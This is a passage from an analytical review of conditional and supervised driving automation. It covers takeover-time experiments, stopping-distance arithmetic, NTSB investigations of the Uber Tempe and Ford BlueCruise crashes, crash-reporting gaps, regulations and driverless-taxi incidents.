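Another test-track experiment had a very different result. In *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), drivers using conditional automation got a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver resumed control and avoided a collision, after both short and longer periods of automation. They responded much as they did when they had been driving all along.

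The two results are compatible. A driver who gets a request to take over doesn't have to judge whether the car can handle the situation. In this experiment the request also came early enough that the driver was back in control when the hazard appeared. Pipkorn thinks the difference in timing is the most likely reason earlier simulator studies found larger effects of automation.

The request also removed much of the surprise. If the same people met the hazard in each condition, as Pipkorn's description suggests, only the first encounter could have been unexpected. The automated periods were also under 15 minutes, about half as long as in Gothenburg. The experiment shows that people can take over well after a short automated drive when they have notice, but not what they would do after months without a request.

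A takeover request also can't help if the car doesn't detect the problem. The Volvo could not have warned its driver about the bag, because the experiment's premise was that the automation did not recognise it. Conditional automation therefore depends on the car detecting when it is reaching its limits, early enough for the driver to take over, including in situations its designers did not foresee.

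A request to take over can be unclear even when the automation's limit is clear. Russell and colleagues cite a simulator study by Banks and Stanton in which nearly a quarter of drivers failed to regain control after a request to intervene. A confusing display had left people unsure whether they or the car was driving.

### The stages of a takeover

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers from conditional automation. Their account of the process has roughly four stages:

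1. The car reaches or foresees a limit and issues a takeover request, which starts the time budget.
2. The person puts down the phone or book, looks up, and moves hands and feet to the controls.
3. The person works out what is happening and makes a first deliberate input. Researchers usually count turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.
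4. The person completes the manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes.

*Takeover time* runs from the request to the first deliberate input, and whatever remains of the time budget is the *takeover buffer*:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Studies use these terms inconsistently, and some stop timing as soon as a hand touches the wheel, which is a poor measure of readiness. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet in position hardly varies between situations, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The time drivers need to understand the situation varies much more.

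The largest meta-analysis, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), covers 129 studies. The mean takeover time in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. People took longer when they had more time available, so, as with braking, a slow response may only mean that the situation was not urgent.

Takeovers during road tests in California look much faster. Across 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But people who test prototypes presumably expect them to fail, so they resemble participants waiting for the signal in a braking experiment.

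The average takeover time is also a bad guide to how much time a car should allow, because a few people take far longer than the rest. Three seconds is longer than the meta-analysis's average, but a car that allowed only that much would still leave a large share of people with no time to act.

Studies disagree about which factors lengthen takeovers. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. But *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that denser traffic shortened takeover times. Results for age also conflict, with older drivers slower than younger ones in one experiment and about as fast in another.

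### Control before awareness

The British government commissioned a larger experiment to find out what people could safely do while their car drove itself. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people who used simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each made eight automated journeys of two to four minutes. On most journeys they had a task, such as playing a phone game or pretending to eat popcorn with cotton balls. The car then signalled them to take over, either because it was approaching roadworks or a traffic jam had cleared.

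The table shows how long participants took on average, and how many completely stopped the activity and put it away. UCL timed people until they touched the pedals or moved the wheel, while Loughborough timed them until they said "Ready to drive".

| Activity | Takeover time, UCL | Takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped, UCL | Fully stopped, Loughborough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 s | 3.2 to 3.6 s | – | – |
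| Drinking water | 3.1 s | 3.9 s | 88% | 88% |
| Eating "popcorn" | 4.0 s | 4.6 s | 81% | 79% |
| Film on a mounted phone | 4.3 s | 4.6 s | 16% | 44% |
| Magazine | 4.3 s | 4.5 s | 90% | 96% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.4 s | 4.7 s | 80% | 83% |
| Game on a handheld phone | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 12% | 83% |

Individual takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. For people watching a film at UCL, the mean was 4.28 seconds and the standard deviation 3.43. A lognormal curve, which is standard for times with a long tail, has a median of 3.3 seconds with that mean and standard deviation, close to the actual median of 3.5. On that curve, about 15% of takeovers would take more than seven seconds and 6% more than ten. These people had up to 30 seconds and were under no pressure, so they might well have been faster in an emergency.

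Their behaviour after taking over was more worrying. Few checked their mirrors, and most looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. Some drove off with a pen or cup in one hand, or kept glancing at a phone that was still playing music. About 17% of drivers at UCL and 10% at Loughborough did not adjust their speed to the roadworks or the faster traffic within the time allowed. A driver who takes the wheel after one second with a film still running has a shorter takeover time than one who first puts the phone down and checks the mirrors, but is probably less ready to drive.

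Some of these results depend on procedure. At UCL, 12% of people fully stopped playing the handheld game, compared with 83% at Loughborough, and differences between the participants can't explain so large a gap. Having to say "Ready to drive" may have prompted people at Loughborough to put the phone away. The instruction to take over as soon as participants felt ready and safe was also vague.

None of these takeovers was a rare event. Each participant received eight requests, knew that each would come within minutes, and faced only mild situations. Someone who had been watching a film for an hour on a real motorway would probably take longer to respond than these participants did, though people may also behave less casually with real traffic around them.

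The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) tested whether better information could help people who have control of the car but don't yet know what is around it. Twelve people played Tetris in a simulator until they had to take over driving. When another vehicle was about to enter their blind spot, a red box appeared around the side mirror. They were less likely to collide with this second hazard when the box flashed conspicuously. With so few people, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result fits the idea that a driver dealing with the reason for the takeover can easily miss something else.

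### Seconds and metres

How much a delay matters depends on the time budget. In the simplest case, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and keeps that speed until the person brakes. With a time budget T and a takeover time τ, the distance left when braking begins is v(T − τ). With a deceleration of a, the car needs v²/2a to stop. It therefore stops in time only if

τ ≤ T − v/2a

Stopping from 100 km/h (62 mph, or 27.8 m/s) uses about 2.0 seconds of the time budget with hard braking at 7 m/s² and about 4.6 seconds with gentle braking at 3 m/s².

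| Time budget | Distance to the obstacle | Latest moment for hard braking | Latest moment for gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 56 m | 0.02 s | Too late |
| 5 s | 139 m | 3.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 7 s | 194 m | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| 8 s | 222 m | 6.0 s | 3.4 s |
| 10 s | 278 m | 8.0 s | 5.4 s |

If a takeover request comes seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle, a driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to take over can stop with about 64 metres to spare. A driver who takes six seconds has 28 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h despite braking hard. Steering around it may take less room, but the driver first has to check that the next lane is free.

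The calculation helps explain an experiment in which 27 people in a simulator lost the automation without warning 2, 5 or 8 seconds before they reached a hazard. Few of those with two seconds got past it safely, while most of those with five or eight seconds did. At motorway speed, almost no one can stop within two seconds, however skilled or alert, so failures in that condition are little evidence of how automation affects drivers. The five-second condition is more informative because it allows enough time for a normal response but not a slow one.

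Lack of time can also affect how people manoeuvre. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes an experiment by Lin in which people reacted equally fast with time budgets of three, four and five seconds, but braked and swerved significantly harder with three or four seconds than with five. Measuring only takeover time would have missed this difference.

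Experiments on sudden automation failures often make the failures easy to anticipate. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, for example, participants practised taking over and then supervised a long series of simulated 15-second bends with their hands resting on the wheel. This is a good way to measure how people detect a drifting car, because it yields many responses from each person. But the participants are ready for the failures, even though no alarm sounds.

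### How much time to allow

Experiments often give drivers seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz gives them ten. A fixed limit suits some people and situations better than others, so several researchers want cars to adjust it.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people each took over from an automated car nine times in a simulator. The car was doing 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway when a crash blocked the road seven seconds ahead. Until then the participants had been doing a memory task with three levels of difficulty. In heavier traffic they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, though it did not make them feel short of time.

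The best results came with a takeover buffer of about five or six seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer of about five or six seconds. This is slightly longer than the 4.6 seconds that gentle braking requires at this speed.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this figure than it seems, because the researchers did not assign the buffers. Everyone had the same seven seconds, so only people who took over within one or two seconds had a buffer of five or six. These people may have been better or more attentive drivers. Liang and colleagues cite another experiment, in which Li and colleagues set the buffer at three, four, five or six seconds. All the takeovers succeeded, and people liked four seconds best.

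More time is not always better, because if a request comes long before people can see the reason for it, they may take it for a false alarm and go back to what they were doing. That risk should grow with every request that seems unnecessary, as it did with the warning beeps in Song and Wolfe's dashcam experiment. Still, one study found that takeovers were safest with 10 to 60 seconds' notice, which is longer than most experiments allow.

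Participants in the 2025 experiment also had good reason to expect a takeover request, because they had practised for ten minutes and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. A better test of surprise would include a request made after people had stopped expecting one. An experiment by Merat and colleagues, described by Russell and colleagues, comes close to this. People drove better after a takeover at a regular six-minute interval than after one triggered by their looking away from the road. Predictability may have helped, but the second group had also been less attentive just before taking over, so the comparison can't separate the effects of predictability and attention.

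Adaptive takeover time budgets only work when the car can detect the problem in advance, as with roadworks or the end of a motorway. In the doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) excludes sudden emergencies, such as an obstacle entering the lane, and says that the car must handle them. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about industrial plants, arguing that the response must be automatic when a failure develops within a few seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

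### Experience and training

Dai and colleagues compared how 26 novices and 25 experienced drivers handled two simulated conflicts that arose while the car was driving itself. After taking over, the experienced drivers strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply. If years of ordinary driving left people badly prepared for takeovers, the experienced drivers should have done no better than the novices. The experienced drivers may also have been older or more confident, but the experiment provides no evidence that routine driving had harmed them.

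Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the people supervising automated plants had mostly learned to run them by hand, and that a later generation would not have those skills. Drivers who take over well today learned in ordinary cars, so someone who uses automation from the first month after passing the test may never take over as well as Dai's experienced group.

Training might make up part of the difference. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues divided 48 new drivers in China into three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to use the automation. The second also studied its limits, the effects of distraction, past crashes and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second and then practised the steps of a takeover.

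Both of the longer courses made people look at the road and respond sooner after a request to take over. The group that had practice also scanned more of the road, took fewer long glances away from it, steered more smoothly and found the task less demanding. The faster responses are more convincing than these other differences, some of which were only just statistically significant. With so many measures, a few could be due to chance.

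The training did not change how much people trusted the automation. That may not matter when a takeover request alerts them, but it could matter a great deal when the car fails without warning, since every driver who crashed in Gothenburg had high trust. Those drivers had also had lessons or written instructions on the automation's limits. Wang and colleagues cite research by DeGuzman and Donmez in which people took over faster after training that stressed their own responsibility than after training on the automation's limits. Teaching drivers their responsibilities therefore seems more useful than teaching them the car's limits.

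Practising a takeover also doesn't prepare people for every reason they might have to take over. Bainbridge argued that nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies. The varied practice that helped airline pilots would be one way to teach these. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which seldom needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training, though car buyers are unlikely to expect this.

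### Whether drivers lose their skill

A driver can take over badly from automation because she has not been driving for the last ten minutes, or because she has driven too little for years. Nearly all the evidence from takeover experiments is about the first cause.

Even a short break from steering affects how people steer afterward. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid obstacles, with and without a period of automatic steering beforehand. After automatic steering, they swerved farther from their path and came closer to a collision, probably because steering relies on a close link between where people look and how they move their hands, which lapses when the car steers. A skill built up over years can't have decayed within one experimental session, so the drivers should recover after steering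 again for a while.

On the separate question of lasting skill loss, Bainbridge states that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly fine judgements of how much to do and when. However, the studies cited alongside that statement compare experienced with inexperienced operators and don't follow anyone whose skill declined. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of computing and other technology, concluded that Bainbridge's ironies persist, but it did not test drivers either.

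How much skill drivers could lose depends on how much practice they keep. An average American who automates half of her mileage still drives nearly 7,000 miles a year herself. That is more than twice what Wang's new drivers had driven in the year before the experiment, so she is unlikely to forget how to steer. Automation also can't take away much practice at emergency braking, because drivers have few near-crashes.

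Anticipation seems more vulnerable, because it develops over thousands of hours of noticing small cues and seeing what follows. A person who watches films during those hours gets none of this practice, and one who supervises the automation without having to respond may get less feedback on what she notices. New drivers could be affected most, because they have the most left to learn.

Researchers could test whether using automation erodes driving skill by following people who have just bought a car with automation and comparing them with buyers of similar cars without it. At the start and again after a year, everyone would drive manually for half an hour before a surprise event, so that any momentary disengagement had time to wear off. If only the automation users did worse after a year, they would have lost skill. Giving some of them regular manual practice, as Bainbridge proposed for plant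 operators, would show whether an hour or two a week is enough to keep it.

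## Evidence from automated driving on public roads

Participants in takeover experiments use automation for an hour or so, while owners use it for months with nobody watching. After a crash, investigators can sometimes tell from the car's records what its sensors had detected and where the driver was looking in the last few seconds.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself around a fixed route. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road throughout and intervene in an emergency, so her job was much like that of a driver using supervised automation. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

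| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classification changes to "bicycle", outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object partly in the lane; car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
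| 1.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; braking suppressed for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Warning sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of her movement and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In effect, Uber's engineers had built in the assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks, as most do. An event that is out-of-distribution for a machine can still be ordinary for a person. Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and anyone watching the road would have recognised a woman with a bicycle.

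Uber had built in the one-second delay to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to let the operator take over, but the car gave her no warning until the delay ended. Even then it planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether. If it had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 17 mph, assuming the brakes reached full force instantly. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In a later reconstruction on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

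The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. This is probably too low, because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds that the Volvo would have taken to stop. It should subtract only the 1.1 seconds that the car, without braking, would have taken to cover its stopping distance of about 21 metres. A driver therefore had about 2.8 seconds to notice and respond after leaving the curve that precedes the crash site, or 4.5 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian. Either should be enough for most attentive drivers, even if surprised.

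The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where she later crashed. But about 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after a warning that the automation was disengaging. She could respond promptly to a request to take over, at least when nothing dangerous was happening.

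The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

This crash supports the idea that supervising automation leaves people less able to respond to hazards than driving does. Someone steering an ordinary car can also watch a phone, but would soon leave the road if they looked down for 26 seconds. Because the operator wasn't watching the road, the crash can't show whether routine driving had shaped her expectations of pedestrians, whether rarity slows responses, or whether training helps. Uber's training did cover pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, but it could only help an operator who was watching.

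### A stopped car in San Antonio

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a supervised system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes this crash and another in Philadelphia. The looming and braking times in the table are calculated from the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph.

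| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 s | Car warns the driver to look at the road |
| 12 s | Honda comes into the line of sight, about 400 metres ahead |
| 8 s | Car warns the driver again |
| 5 s | Looming of the Honda reaches 0.2 per second |
| 2.4 s | Last moment to stop by braking at 7 m/s² |
| 0 s | Impact, with no braking or evasive steering |

The driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief glances at the road. The NTSB gives the total length of these brief glances as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. The last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. In the recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed, nearly all drivers braked within a second if looming had already passed 0.2 when they looked back at the road. The Ford driver probably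 looked away again too soon to notice that the Honda was stationary.

Ford's monitoring camera issues a warning when a driver looks away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the clock. The system therefore classified this driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Its earlier warning, eight seconds before impact, left him more than five seconds to start braking hard. But the warning was only a prompt to look at the road, and a quick glance was enough to end it.

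The car's response also depended on which events were common. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, a sign or a bridge can be misclassified as a stopped car, and braking for one could endanger the traffic behind. In signal detection terms, Ford had set a very high response criterion for a rare hazard. Emergency braking was available at that speed, but it required a more certain detection than Ford expected from its sensors for a stationary vehicle at night. A driver on a quiet motorway also has little reason to expect a stopped vehicle, so the driver and the car were both likely to miss the same hazard.

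Shortly before the crash, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control had come up behind the same Honda and changed lanes quickly to avoid it. She had as much reason to expect a clear road as the Ford driver, so that expectation alone can't explain the crash. The NTSB blamed distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. In support, it cited Kosovicheva and colleagues' finding that viewers missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of clips contained one. The finding helps explain how someone could miss a hazard in a brief glance, but not why the Ford driver kept looking away. The 57% average also included milder hazards than a stopped car on a motorway.

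The contrast with the Chevrolet driver favours the proposition about supervision, but the comparison involves only two people, and drivers without automation also crash while reading navigation screens. The case fits the idea that drivers expect common conditions, but it doesn't show that years of routine driving produced that expectation, and it can't show whether training would have helped. Like Uber's operator, the Ford driver had responded quickly to explicit requests. The car had prompted him to hold the wheel twice earlier in the trip, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds.

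The Philadelphia crash, a week later, is poor evidence for any of the four propositions. Another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit. The monitoring camera recorded her facing the windscreen for the last five seconds, but she was probably using a phone held in front of her. At her speed she could have seen the nearer stopped car for about five seconds, unless the car ahead blocked her view. At the speed limit she would have had nearly eight. Alcohol, speed or the phone could each explain why she didn't respond. The driver ahead noticed the stopped cars in time to swerve around them, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

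A crash just after automation was in use does not necessarily mean that the driver failed to take over. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Tesla that ran into a house in Katy, Texas. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most capable supervised system, but manually overrode it before the crash.

### Crash rates and the missing denominator

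Crash investigations can't show whether supervised automation makes crashes more or less likely overall. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, that compared Nissan and BMW cars from the 2013 to 2019 model years. Some had supervised automation, while others of the same or similar models had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, the IIHS found that the cars with supervised automation did not have lower crash rates, and it concluded that the systems are mainly a convenience.

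Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without automation can make large effects look small, because owners don't use automation all the time. If drivers use it for 10% of their miles, doubling their crash rate during those miles raises their overall rate by only 10%, and halving it lowers the overall rate by 5%. Researchers could easily miss either change.

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if supervised automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten. Tesla learns of most of its crashes automatically from its cars and many other manufacturers don't, so these figures can't show that Teslas are more dangerous. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a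 post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB contacted the company.

Even a complete list of crashes would not show how well people supervise automation. Researchers would also need to know how often the automation failed and how often the driver corrected it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 crashes would result if the automation failed a million times and drivers corrected 99.9% of the failures, or if it failed 10,000 times and drivers corrected 90%. Drivers in the second case would be 100 times as likely to miss a failure.

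Cars seldom record drivers' successful interventions. Ford's driver-monitoring module stores data only after an event such as an airbag deployment, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, so it stores nothing when a driver sees a stopped car early and steers gently around it. A useful intervention can even be recorded as a crash. In one of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane and hit a parked car, but may have prevented a head-on collision.

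### What owners believe and learn

Drivers can correct a failure promptly only if they know what the car will and won't do. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars with supervised automation what happens when the driver steers within the lane, for instance to give a lorry more room. The automatic steering stayed on in the Ford and Nissan systems but switched off in the Tesla and General Motors systems of that time.

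Most owners of all four makes thought that it stayed on. A driver who moves over for a lorry and then lets go of the wheel may therefore believe that the car is steering when it isn't. Many owners also thought they could drive hands-free for long periods in cars that required hands on the wheel. The survey probably understates such confusion, because it included only people who could find information about the automation on a picture of the dashboard. But it measured beliefs and intentions, so it can't show how often these mistakes lead to trouble.

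Drivers learn some features of their cars very well. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to supervised automation while they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car checked whether they were holding the wheel by sensing small steering movements. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

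The researchers analysed 3,858 reminders from 1,233 trips, about three per trip. Over the month, drivers responded to reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate. They also looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities and triggered more first reminders. They were locked out 16 times in total, though less often as the month went on. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the car responded.

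This is some of the best evidence that routine use of automation shapes behaviour, because the study recorded changes in the same people over time. The drivers adapted to the reminders, which they met several times a trip, rather than to a failure they might never meet. The San Antonio driver's pattern of glances is consistent with similar learning. However, the study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and no group driving without automation. It also didn't test how the drivers responded to a hazard. Faster responses to reminders might even help in an emergency, if the car detects it and gives a warning.

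Drivers also intervene before anything goes wrong. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and of a test version of Full Self-Driving, which also works on ordinary streets. Drivers switched the automation off when they expected it to fail, steer erratically or run a red light. They also did so because a passenger was uneasy or people in other cars were getting angry, and some did so because they enjoyed driving.

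These interviews describe part of the missing denominator but don't measure it. They also suggest that unreliable automation may keep people alert. Drivers said one reason they switched off the test version of Full Self-Driving was that they expected it to fail, but they didn't give this reason for switching off standard Autopilot. Older research cited in the NTSB's Tempe report similarly found that people were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. The interviewees were mostly enthusiasts from online forums, and 91% were men, so they may have understood the systems better than the average owner.

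Some also switched the automation off on unfamiliar roads, where they did not trust it. If this is common, people supervise the automation mostly on roads they know well, and simulator studies suggest that drivers' minds are more likely to wander on such roads.

### How rules divide the task

The United States has no federal standard for how well a car with supervised automation must check that the driver is watching the road. After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB called for performance standards for these systems, better driver monitoring and mandatory recording of crash data. It also wants Ford's cameras to add up short glances away from the road and to tell a driver watching traffic from one looking at a phone in front of the windscreen.

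Another American rule adds protection that doesn't depend on the driver noticing a hazard. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to brake automatically and avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds up to 90 mph, they must at least start braking. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in San Antonio, would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard 45 metres away. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed would cut the probability of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

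UN Regulation No. 157, which covers conditional automation for lane keeping on motorways, requires the car to check that somebody is available to take over. The car requests a takeover by issuing a *transition demand*. If nobody responds, it must begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but may start sooner after a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

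This last duty is essential because the system often cannot give ten seconds' notice. The regulation originally limited the system to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. A later amendment allows 130 km/h, at which it covers 361 metres. The longest-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres. At 130 km/h, a car with that radar could detect an obstacle no more than five seconds before reaching it.

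Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a similar division in law. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives but must be ready to respond to a transition demand. Liability returns once the person takes over or the time allowed for doing so runs out. The law therefore relies on people being able to get ready to drive in that time, but in the government's experiment some were still holding a pen or a cup when they took over.

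Few private cars have offered conditional automation. Mercedes-Benz began selling it in Germany in 2022. Ford plans a 2028 launch for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). In March 2026, Newsday reported that no fully autonomous vehicles were on sale to the American public. Most owners who use driving automation still have to supervise it.

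### Stopping without a driver

Some supervised systems can also slow or stop the car without the driver's help. BlueCruise does this only if the driver ignores repeated warnings. It then brakes to 6 mph or to a complete stop, depending on whether it can detect the lane markings and whether there is a vehicle ahead. The San Antonio driver kept resetting the warning timer, so the car never reached that stage.

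Stopping is also not always safe. Both Ford crashes happened because cars had stopped in a live lane at night. An automated car that stops there when its system has no better option creates the same hazard for everyone behind it, including people supervising automation that does not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed.

When faced with unusual events, some driverless taxis have failed in ways that few human drivers would. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo taxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how a vehicle facing that way would move. Human drivers might also have been confused, but two of them would have been less likely to make the same mistake than two taxis running the same software.

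A more serious failure happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually a good response to a crash, but a person who knew that someone was under the car would not have moved it.

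Driverless cars can still need human help. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across parts of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the dark signals as four-way stops, but some first sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and cars blocked junctions. Remote help that works well for isolated problems can fail when one unusual event affects a whole fleet.

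These incidents don't show that driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. This is strong evidence that a machine can avoid most of the serious crashes people have in ordinary city traffic. It is much weaker evidence about any particular rare event. At the average American rate, human drivers would be involved in only about one fatal crash over that distance, and most types of unusual emergency would not occur often enough to compare.

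### Whether to keep a human fallback

The case for keeping a person in the driving seat is that people can understand situations the designers never considered. They can tell what a tow truck is doing, and they know not to move a car with someone underneath it. The Tesla owners who took over because they expected trouble also show that some supervisors intervene early. When a system can predict that it will reach a limit, most people can take over if they get a clear request and enough time, as they did in the takeover experiments.

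The case against relying on people to take over is strongest when the car fails without warning. The person may have only a few seconds and no reason to think anything is wrong. On Victor's test track, 28% of drivers in the later experiments hit an obstacle they were looking at, and in Tempe the Uber operator looked up only a second before impact. Better monitoring might have caught the operator's inattention, but it would be less help to a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to brake.

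A supervisor who is often inattentive could still prevent many crashes. Suppose an unaided driver misses one hazard in 100 and crashes each time. If an automated car also misses one in 100, but its supervisor corrects two-thirds of those failures, only one hazard in 300 causes a crash. But if the manufacturer relies on the supervisor and releases a car that misses one hazard in ten, one in 30 causes a crash, more than three times the unaided driver's rate. In this example, the car and supervisor together are safer than the unaided driver only if the car misses fewer than 3% of hazards.

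Before the Tempe crash, Uber held back the car's emergency braking partly because an operator was there to intervene, and it had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, it restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. With these changes, the car still had a human fallback but depended on it less.
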